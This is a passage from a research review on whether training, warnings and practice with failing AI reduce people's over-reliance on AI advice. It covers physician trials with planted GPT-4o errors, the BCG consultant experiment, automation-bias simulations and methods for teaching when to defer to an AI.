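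If the explanation is right, a warning is most useful when people can easily check the AI's answer, as when a lawyer can look up a court case in two minutes. When people can't check, the warning mostly makes them reject answers on a hunch.

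## What trained doctors and consultants do when the AI is wrong

The lessons and warnings described so far took two hours at most. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomised trials with doctors who had far more training than that. None of the trials compared trained doctors with untrained ones, although several reports cite the first as evidence that training works.

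### Diagnosis with and without ChatGPT

The first trial enrolled 60 licensed doctors, and 58 finished. All of them took a course on AI first. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes at least ten hours on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS says the course lasted 20 hours and that the doctors also learned to recognise when the AI is wrong.

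After the course, a randomly chosen half of the doctors could use GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or contradicted each one, for their final diagnosis and for sensible next steps. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports average scores of 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same amount of time.

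GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, but answers also earned marks for thoroughness, so a doctor who agreed with GPT-4o but wrote a shorter answer would have scored lower too. The doctors outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases. According to LUMS, these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that GPT-4o seemed to have missed.

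The researchers planted no errors in this trial, so it is mainly evidence about how much access to GPT-4o helps. In the second trial, they tested what doctors do with wrong advice.

### Planted errors in half the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult a GPT-4o recommendation for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

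| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with errors was twice as large, and the doctors' first-choice diagnosis in those cases was right only about 62% of the time.

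The doctor's diagnosis was therefore wrong in about 38% of the flawed cases. If every planted error pointed to a wrong diagnosis, doctors over-relied on the AI in at most 38% of these cases, and probably fewer, since they also make mistakes of their own. But only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors had no effect on the others, the upper limit among those who did consult it rises to somewhat over half.

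*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration of this second trial, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the comparison group had correct advice, which raises scores. Suppose a doctor would get 65% on these cases without advice and 85% with good advice. If this doctor spots all three planted errors, ignores them and works those cases out unaided, the average over all six cases is 75%, ten points below a similar doctor in the comparison group, even though the doctor has shown no automation bias.

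How much of the real gap came from over-reliance therefore depends on how well these doctors would have done without AI. If they would have scored more than about 62% on the flawed cases, the wrong advice lowered their scores. They may well have done that well, because the comparison group averaged 85% even though about 30% of its members did not consult ChatGPT. Trained doctors without AI scored only 43% in the first trial, but its cases may have been harder. A third group working without AI would have resolved this uncertainty.

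### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help doctors notice wrong AI advice. All 72 doctors, again trained in AI, worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half first saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and then saw an accuracy rating and a coloured light beside each recommendation, with red meaning low confidence. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

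Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), probably because the red lights stopped some of them from accepting wrong advice that their training had not taught them to catch. The green lights may also have reassured doctors who would otherwise have rejected sound advice. The total score does not separate the two effects.

The benchmark figure probably helped little and may have done harm. It describes ChatGPT's usual accuracy, but the researchers had made half of its recommendations wrong, so a doctor who relied on the figure would have trusted them too much. The light was the only part that showed doctors which recommendations to doubt.

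The trial probably overstates the light's benefit, for two reasons. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, so the other three models had no reason to make the same mistakes. When an error arises naturally, all four models may make it, and the light would then be green. Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in a clinic. If the whole benefit came from the flawed cases, the light raised scores by about 15 points on each of them. With errors in 5% of recommendations, it would raise the average score by about 0.8 points, minus whatever doctors lost by heeding false alarms.

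The light also differs from training because it provides a second opinion on each case, which can help a doctor without making them any better at judging advice. Later experiments with other cues belong under feedback during use.

### What the training contributed

Every doctor in all three trials had training. The second and third trials therefore make it likely that over-reliance survives 20 hours of lessons, but they cannot show whether it would have been worse without them. The first trial has the same gap. It filled only one row of the table that a test of training would need:

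| | With GPT-4o | Without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained doctors | 71.4% | 42.6% |
| Untrained doctors | not tested | not tested |

The difference between 71.4% and 42.6% is the effect of giving GPT-4o to doctors who had taken the course. The course itself added nothing if untrained doctors would also have scored about 71% with GPT-4o, but it added a great deal if they would have scored 50%.

Several accounts of the trial nonetheless credit the training. The paper concludes that its results underscore "the critical need for AI education". LUMS goes further, presenting the trial as a sign that access to AI is not enough and that training in evaluating its output is essential. AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas* notes that the gains were largest among less experienced doctors and those who seldom used language models, and treats this as evidence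 of the value of training. But all the doctors had the same training, so the pattern shows only who gained most from access to GPT-4o.

A better argument for the training compares this trial with earlier ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. It also mentions recent work suggesting that AI may help more when combined with literacy training. Training may explain why AI helped in this trial and not in the earlier one, but so could the different model or the different doctors. The Pakistani doctors scored 43% without AI, so they also had a lot of room to improve.

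### Consultants who had a lesson in prompting

An older experiment did assign the training at random. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and other academics tested 758 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) is the company's account of the experiment.

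About half of the consultants had to advise a fictitious clothing company on questions such as which of its three brands to invest in. They worked from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial results. The problem had one right answer, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong on the first attempt. Consultants could still solve it by studying the material themselves or by prompting GPT-4 to reason more carefully.

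One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and about 30 minutes of training. The training began with good practice in using GPT-4 and a worked example. Participants then tried GPT-4 on a similar task that they had just done alone. They also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem.

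About 85% of the consultants without AI found the right answer. According to MIT Sloan, the share was 13 percentage points lower (a little over 70%) among those with GPT-4, and 24 points lower (about 60%) among those who also had the training. So at least 15% of the consultants who would have solved the problem alone got it wrong because they used GPT-4. In the trained group, which had been warned about this, the figure was at least 28%.

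The consultants had good reason to take care, because their results counted towards their annual bonuses and the company told their managers who was in the top fifth. A lack of incentives may explain some of the copying in experiments with flat pay, but it is a poor explanation here.

The evidence that GPT-4 did harm is stronger than the evidence that the training added to it. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 126 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups runs from about −1 to 23 points. Adjusting for differences between the consultants, as the researchers did, could narrow the interval somewhat. The experiment is good evidence that this training did little to protect people, and weaker evidence that it made them perform worse.

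The other half of the consultants worked on ideas for new products, a task that suited GPT-4, and those who used it did 40% better than those who did not. On that task, the further people moved from GPT-4's draft, the worse their work tended to be, so one should not conclude that the consultants ought to have been more sceptical in general.

### Why instruction might increase reliance

Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Someone who has just learned to write good prompts may believe that a good prompt is enough to prevent errors. On this account, the course's warning raised the perceived chance of an error, one of the terms in the checking formula, and the prompting lesson lowered it again.

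The practice exercise could have had a similar effect. Participants tried GPT-4 on a task they had just finished, so they could compare its work with their own. If it did well, they had firsthand evidence that it was good at this kind of task, and people may give that more weight than a trainer's warning.

Training in prompting may also have led consultants to keep questioning GPT-4 instead of reading the interviews and the spreadsheet. Many participants told the researchers informally that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing, and better prompts may have produced more convincing reasons for the wrong brand. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. That description fits both groups that used GPT-4, but it does not explain why the trained group did worse.

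These explanations are guesses, because the experiment did not vary the parts of the half-hour separately. A researcher could test the first explanation by asking people how confident they were, and the last by recording how long they spent on the spreadsheet.

The result also complicates the idea that warnings help when people can find the right answer themselves. Most of these consultants could, as the group without AI showed, but the warning did not protect them. The effort of checking may explain this. Checking a tissue sample took only a glance, but a consultant had to redo most of the analysis to find out whether GPT-4 had chosen the wrong brand.

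GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the particular problem it got wrong matters little today. But courses still commonly combine prompt-writing with critical evaluation. Those in the Lahore trials did, so they may not have reduced over-reliance at all.

### A lecture and a case for medical students

Medical schools have begun to combine teaching about what AI can and cannot do with practice using it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tested a lecture followed by a practice case with 185 second-year students. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

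Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. So about one student in seven did worse after consulting the AI, even though they had attended a lecture on AI's limitations. There was no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so its effect on that number is unknown. Some students might also have improved or worsened their rankings just by thinking about the case again.

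The students who were weakest at first improved the most. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because people who score badly once tend to score closer to average the next time, and students who already had a good ranking had little room to improve.

Hayden and colleagues also report that students did not seem to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. Students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both gave the AI higher influence ratings than students whose accuracy did not change. But the students rated only how much the AI had influenced them, so someone whose ranking changed because of the AI should give a high rating whether the change helped or hurt. To find out whether students can recognise harmful advice, the researchers would have to ask them which of their changes they thought were mistakes.

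### A trial that would isolate the effect of training

The most important change is to randomise the training. Some doctors would take the AI course and others a course of the same length on an unrelated medical subject. All would then see the same recommendations, some right and some wrong. The consultant experiment is a reason to add a third group that learns only how to use the AI. Comparing this group with the doctors who take the full course would show whether lessons in evaluating output offset any overconfidence caused by lessons in prompting.

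Doctors should also answer both before and after seeing the advice, as in the hotel-review experiment, and do a few cases without AI. That would separate mistakes caused by over-reliance from those they would have made on their own.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors gave 736 answers, first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether the sources that came with the model's answer supported it. The figures below use the measures of relative reliance that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.

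| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer when wrong at first | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

When doctors thought a source supported the answer, they were much more willing to accept it and worse at telling good advice from bad. The citations may not have caused this, because doctors may have judged sources more favorably when they already believed the answer. Overall accuracy rose, but that figure doesn't show that doctors gave up their own right answer in 65% of the cases where the model was wrong but seemed to have support.

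A trial of training would also have to be larger than those in Pakistan. The number of decisions about wrong advice that each group needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the over-reliance rates without and with training. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If training lowers over-reliance from 60% to 45%, each group needs about 170 decisions. One doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other, so three decisions from one doctor carry less information than one decision each from three doctors. With three wrong recommendations per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, each group needs about 80 doctors. Two groups would need about 160, more than twice as many as the largest of the Lahore trials, and the prompting-only group would bring the total to about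 240.

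## Practice with an AI that fails

The courses described so far mostly told people about AI's mistakes. Another approach lets trainees experience the mistakes themselves. They rely on an AI that fails, then learn from feedback that it failed. If the training works, they raise their estimate of how often the AI goes wrong and check it more carefully.

A warning can also raise the perceived chance of an error, but experiencing a failure may do more. People who read that an AI can err may assume they would notice. After accepting a wrong answer, they know they missed the error, see its consequences, and can work out which check would have caught it. Practice could therefore also change two other terms in the checking formula: the chance of catching an error and the perceived loss from missing one.

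Trainees can only practice dealing with an AI's mistakes if it makes some, and a reliable AI makes few. If an AI gets one answer in 100 wrong, a trainee who sees ten answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing a mistake. Trainers therefore usually plant mistakes, which makes the AI look less reliable than it is.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Psychologists in Berlin ran several of the classic experiments on a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, names the fault and proposes a repair. Participants can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but each reading stays hidden until they click on it, so the researchers can record which ones they check. Participants also have two other jobs at the same time, so checking takes attention away from those.

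Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008) used the simulation to compare people who experienced rare failures of the aid during training with people who only heard that it could fail. They measured checking by whether people looked at the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis before accepting it. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the necessary readings, but not all of them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. That is about five of the 24 participants, which is too few to show whether the training prevented errors. The people who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally been checking less, but this is only a correlation.

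A companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a different kind of failure. It analysed data from 23 engineering students, all of whom had been told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. For the rest, the aid caught all ten.

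Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only heard that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
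| Readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made students watch the system more closely and catch the next fault it missed. Students who had only heard a warning caught up as soon as the system missed a fault during the test. But neither group became more careful about diagnoses.

The last row is an imperfect comparison of the two groups, because both had met missed alarms by the fourteenth fault. Even with this recent evidence that the aid could fail, about three quarters of the students followed its wrong diagnosis. The figures for checking diagnoses are a fairer comparison, because the researchers measured checking over the first nine faults, before the second group had met any failure.

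In 2006, the three researchers who ran the first experiment had found the reverse pattern. Trainees who were given wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings more often when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues point out that people can therefore become wary of one function without losing trust in the whole system. The disadvantage is that a trainer has to include every kind of failure that people will need to catch.

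Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) compared the two kinds of failure. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automation was fully reliable for one group, missed faults for another and misdiagnosed them for a third. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with automation that failed in both ways. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned to worry about missing alarms and to take any alarm as a sign that the system was working. Overall, wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults did. The training had left the groups with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test.

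Research on error management training, in which learners explore a task freely and their trainers encourage them to make mistakes, gives more reason to hope that lessons carry over from one kind of problem to another. *Effectiveness of error management training* (2008), a meta-analysis, found that the training helped more on new tasks that differed in structure from the training tasks (an effect size of 0.80) than on similar ones. But those learners were studying their own mistakes, and someone who watches a machine fail may learn only about that machine's failure.

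Chatbots can also fail in both ways, by stating something false or leaving out something important. Practice at spotting court cases that a chatbot invented may not help a lawyer notice when it leaves out a real one.

### One failure at the start

Manzey and colleagues tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts. They gave 88 engineering students several hours of practice in diagnosing faults by hand, then introduced the aid. It made no mistakes in a short practice run. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that the researchers still warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and told them to cross-check every diagnosis.

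For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the main session. Anyone who ordered the wrong repair found out quickly, because the alarm stayed red. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
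| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Everyone had received the warning, so this is good evidence that experiencing a failure has an effect beyond that of being warned about one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. But a single failure did seem to reduce it here, though the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

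Almost all of the difference came from students who saw the second failure after five correct diagnoses. Among those who saw it after 20, three students without an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two who had seen an early failure. The experiment therefore does not show that an early failure still prevents errors after a long run of correct diagnoses.

Manzey and colleagues nonetheless describe the effect on behaviour as enduring. Over the 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not change significantly during the session.

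Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. So students came to trust the aid again but kept checking it, which is the reverse of what Peters and Scharlau found. This is another reason not to judge training by trust ratings.

### Checking without noticing

More checking does not always catch more errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a reading they needed. The other five had looked at every necessary reading, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four recalled the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low.

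An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues found the same thing with the same simulation. Of 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues call this failure "looking-but-not-seeing". People who caught the error had not opened noticeably more readings, but they spent longer on each one that did not fit the diagnosis.

Practice can therefore teach people to check only superficially. A chatbot user who has learned to open every cited source but only glances at it will score well on a measure that counts clicks. Trainers need to test whether people catch errors as well as whether they check.

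### When the first answers are right

People who start using a new tool often see it work well before they see it fail. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

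The experiment shows that professionals can severely over-rely on an AI after it starts with a run of correct suggestions. That run may have made the radiologists less careful, but they all saw correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order mattered.

The severity of earlier failures may also matter. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an experiment on people working with a robot, found that trust fell more when a failure followed a mild one than when it followed a severe one, probably because a mild failure leads people to expect only mild failures. A course that used only trivial chatbot mistakes might create the same expectation, though the experiment measured trust in a robot, not reliance on its advice.

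### Practice conversations with a chatbot

In the life-support simulation, a red light showed people that they had ordered the wrong repair. Chatbot users rarely get a signal that clear. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn from a chatbot's failures without such a signal.

In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. An AI then advised them on five of the questions. Some students discussed each question with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. On the first four questions, the advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Half the students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the AI argued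 against a correct answer that the student had given and was about 95% sure of.

| Switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students became warier of the bad chatbot only if they received feedback. Without it, those whose chatbot had been wrong four times in a row were no less likely to believe it the fifth time. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, Jones and colleagues used a fifth question that students were unsure about. A chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of them, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%. The instructions had told students that the chatbot might be wrong and that they should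 think critically. Students rated the bad chatbot as wrong more often than the good one, but this did not change whether they followed its advice.

Feedback can also increase over-reliance. In the conversations where the chatbot had been right before, feedback raised the share of students who accepted its final wrong answer from 38% to 67%. It lowered that share from 48% to 21% when the chatbot had been wrong before. If the AI makes no mistakes during a practice session and a trainer confirms every answer, people could become more likely to accept the next wrong one.

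The students had learned how much to trust the chatbot overall, but not how to judge a particular answer. The first experiment shows this more clearly, because the chatbot's final answer was right for about half of the students. All 123 had received feedback during practice, and the chatbot always disagreed with their initial answer. They switched to 76% of its right answers and 82% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of about −0.2, which was not significantly different from zero. After four wrong answers from the chatbot, 61% of students still switched to its answer on the fifth question.

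Students felt least sure about these questions, so they had little knowledge to judge the answers by. They did better on questions they felt confident about. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had any track record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.8.

### Abandoning an AI that does better than people

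Practice with failures can also discourage people from using an AI that would improve their results. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. Someone who stops using the AI after seeing it fail would make 30 errors per 100 cases instead of 10.

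*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to errors by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. First, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

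A participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and cared only about the average payoff, would bid 50 cents times that success rate.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Bid matching the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents when the tool's success rate justified a drop of 20 cents, so they did not overreact to further errors. The low bids after one error may have had causes other than algorithm aversion, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability or disliked the effort. Nobody saw a tool that made no errors, so the experiment cannot show how much the first error lowered bids.

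Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because earlier research had found that people think less of a model that fails at easy tasks. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain. These averages do not show whether people learned which diagrams the tool was bad at. Someone who had learned this would bid less for those diagrams and more for the others, so their average bid might not change.

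*Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) summarises research on how to reduce aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people are much less averse to an algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. Filiz and colleagues found in 2021 that aversion may fade as people get regular feedback on how often an algorithm succeeds. A practice session should therefore expose the AI's mistakes and also tell people when they have rejected a right answer, so that they learn when their scepticism was misplaced.

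### When practice improves discrimination

Practice is most likely to help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the AI's errors follow a pattern people can learn to recognise, as when a chatbot makes most of its errors in citing court cases. If the errors are random, trainees can learn only how often the AI is wrong. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

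Trainees, like people who get a warning, need a working way to check the AI's answers. In the life-support simulation, the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and the students had spent hours learning to interpret them. A student who checked the readings properly had no reason to reject a correct diagnosis. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 about questions they were unsure of had no comparable check, so feedback could only raise or lower their trust in the chatbot.

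Even the life-support experiments do not prove that practice improved discrimination. Manzey and colleagues counted how many people followed a wrong diagnosis, but not how many rejected a right one, so d′ cannot be calculated. Payment plus feedback did raise d′ in Shaw and Nave's third study, but the experiment could not show how much each contributed. A direct test would give two groups the same feedback on the same number of answers, but include wrong answers for only one group. Both groups would then judge a new mix of right and wrong answers, including some kinds of error neither had seen.

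## Choosing which failures to show

A trainee learning where an AI fails has time for perhaps ten examples. If the AI has a weak spot that makes up 5% of cases, ten random examples will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). Researchers have therefore tried to choose examples that each stand for a region, meaning a recognisable group of cases where the AI is clearly better or worse than the person.

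Suppose a tax adviser asks a chatbot equal numbers of routine and cross-border questions. The adviser is right 70% of the time on each kind.

| | Routine questions | Cross-border questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the chatbot's answer | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Never accepts it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts it on routine questions only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

An adviser who knows only the chatbot's overall accuracy should ignore it. An adviser who knows where it is weak gets 12.5 more questions right in every 100, without spotting any errors by reading the answers. This adviser still rejects 20 of the chatbot's 67.5 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 30%, but cannot do better without being able to judge individual answers.

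The gain depends on how well the adviser can tell the two kinds of question apart. If the adviser recognises each kind with probability *p*, average accuracy is 55% + 27.5% × *p*, which is 77% when *p* is 0.8. If *p* is below about 0.55, the adviser would do better to ignore the chatbot.

### Examples of what a model looks for

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) made an early attempt at selecting examples to teach people the patterns a model had found, so that people could use and correct those patterns. They trained people to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones by writers who had only imagined a stay, a task the model got right 86% of the time. Each tutorial had ten reviews, with the words that most influenced the model highlighted.

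Some people saw random reviews. For others, a program chose reviews that together contained as many of the model's important words as possible, giving more weight to the more important ones. A third method counted a word only if it appeared in two reviews at least three places apart, because spaced repetition helps memory.

In the first experiment, 480 people then judged 20 new reviews without help. Those who had done a tutorial got about 60% right. All the tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for random examples and for a written list of guidelines. Selected examples were no better than random ones. About 90% of people given both guidelines and selected examples called their tutorial useful, more than in any other group, but they were no more accurate.

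Interviews with 16 students suggest why. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven memorised words such as "Chicago" or matched patterns. People who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city because they can't describe particular places, but the examples didn't explain this. The model had also classified all ten reviews correctly, so the examples gave no practice in recognising when to doubt it.

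### Choosing examples by their effect on the learner

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing examples that teach people when to hand a question to an AI. The method models the learner as starting with a habit, such as handing over any question they are likely to get wrong. In this model, each training example adds a rule, either "use the AI" or "answer it yourself", that covers every case whose similarity to the example is above a threshold. For a new case, the learner follows the examples that cover it, giving more weight to the more similar ones if they disagree. If no example covers it, the learner falls back on habit.

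To measure similarity, a program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on related subjects lie close together. In the simulations, the similarity of two texts x and x′ was

K(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|²)

which is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method works only if people's own sense of similarity is roughly the same.

The program then works out whether the AI or the person is likely to do better on each case in a large set. It picks the example and threshold that would most reduce

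total loss = loss from the AI's answers on cases the learner would hand over + loss from the learner's answers on the rest

The method adds each further example in the same way. The designer can also require that all the cases an example covers have the same best decision. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, with this requirement and if people learn as assumed in the model, the method reduces loss by at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would.

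Careful selection matters most when a lesson is short. With simulated learners who followed the model exactly, four carefully selected examples raised accuracy on an image-sorting task from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four examples chosen only to cover the range of images raised it to 94.6%. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%.

In the lesson for real people, the learner answers a question or hands it to the AI, then sees the right answer and the AI's answer. The learner then sees two related cases, one just inside the edge of the region and one just outside it, along with words typical of the region. Finally, the learner writes down a rule, which stays available during the test.

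In the experiment, 150 online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 had nine of these lessons. Another had examples chosen with an older method called LIME, without the cases at the edge of each region. A third had no lessons but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the right answer.

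| | New method | LIME | No lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they handed to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People who wrote correct rules | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

People who took the new lessons did not clearly do better than people who had no lessons, but the group without lessons had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The comparison with LIME is fairer in that respect, though we can't tell from it whether the choice of examples or the extra cases made the difference.

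People who wrote correct rules scored 62.8 overall, and those who did not scored 53.5, though better readers may have been better at both writing rules and answering questions. Even people with correct rules did not follow them consistently. They scored 53 on the questions they handed over to the AI. Following the rules should have brought that score near 100, at least for the nine topics in the lessons, because the AI was always right on its good topics.

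The other half drew the wrong lesson. For example, one participant saw the AI fail on a question about films and concluded that it was bad at comparing release dates.

### Describing the regions in words

A later method, IntegrAI, gives learners the rule instead of leaving them to work it out. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded how people did on a task alone and when they chose to use the AI. A program then searched for regions with the largest

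gain = Σ (loss under the person's present habits − loss if the person follows the region's rule)

where the sum runs over the cases in the region. Each region must be neither too small nor too large, most of its cases must have the same best decision, and its gain must exceed a minimum.

The most useful lesson therefore depends on the learner. A tax adviser who always accepts the chatbot's answers would get 15 more questions right per 100 with a rule about cross-border questions, but would gain nothing from a rule about routine ones. An adviser who never accepts the chatbot's answers would get 12.5 more right with the routine rule and gain nothing from the cross-border rule.

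A language model then writes a short summary of each region, based on 15 cases from inside it and five from outside. The program adds to these examples the outside case that best fits the summary and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model writes a new summary. In one illustration, the first summary mentioned highways at night but not that they had no traffic. After two corrections, the summary described clear, uncongested highways at night.

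In training, called onboarding, people try a case from each region and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the region, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and more cases from the region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

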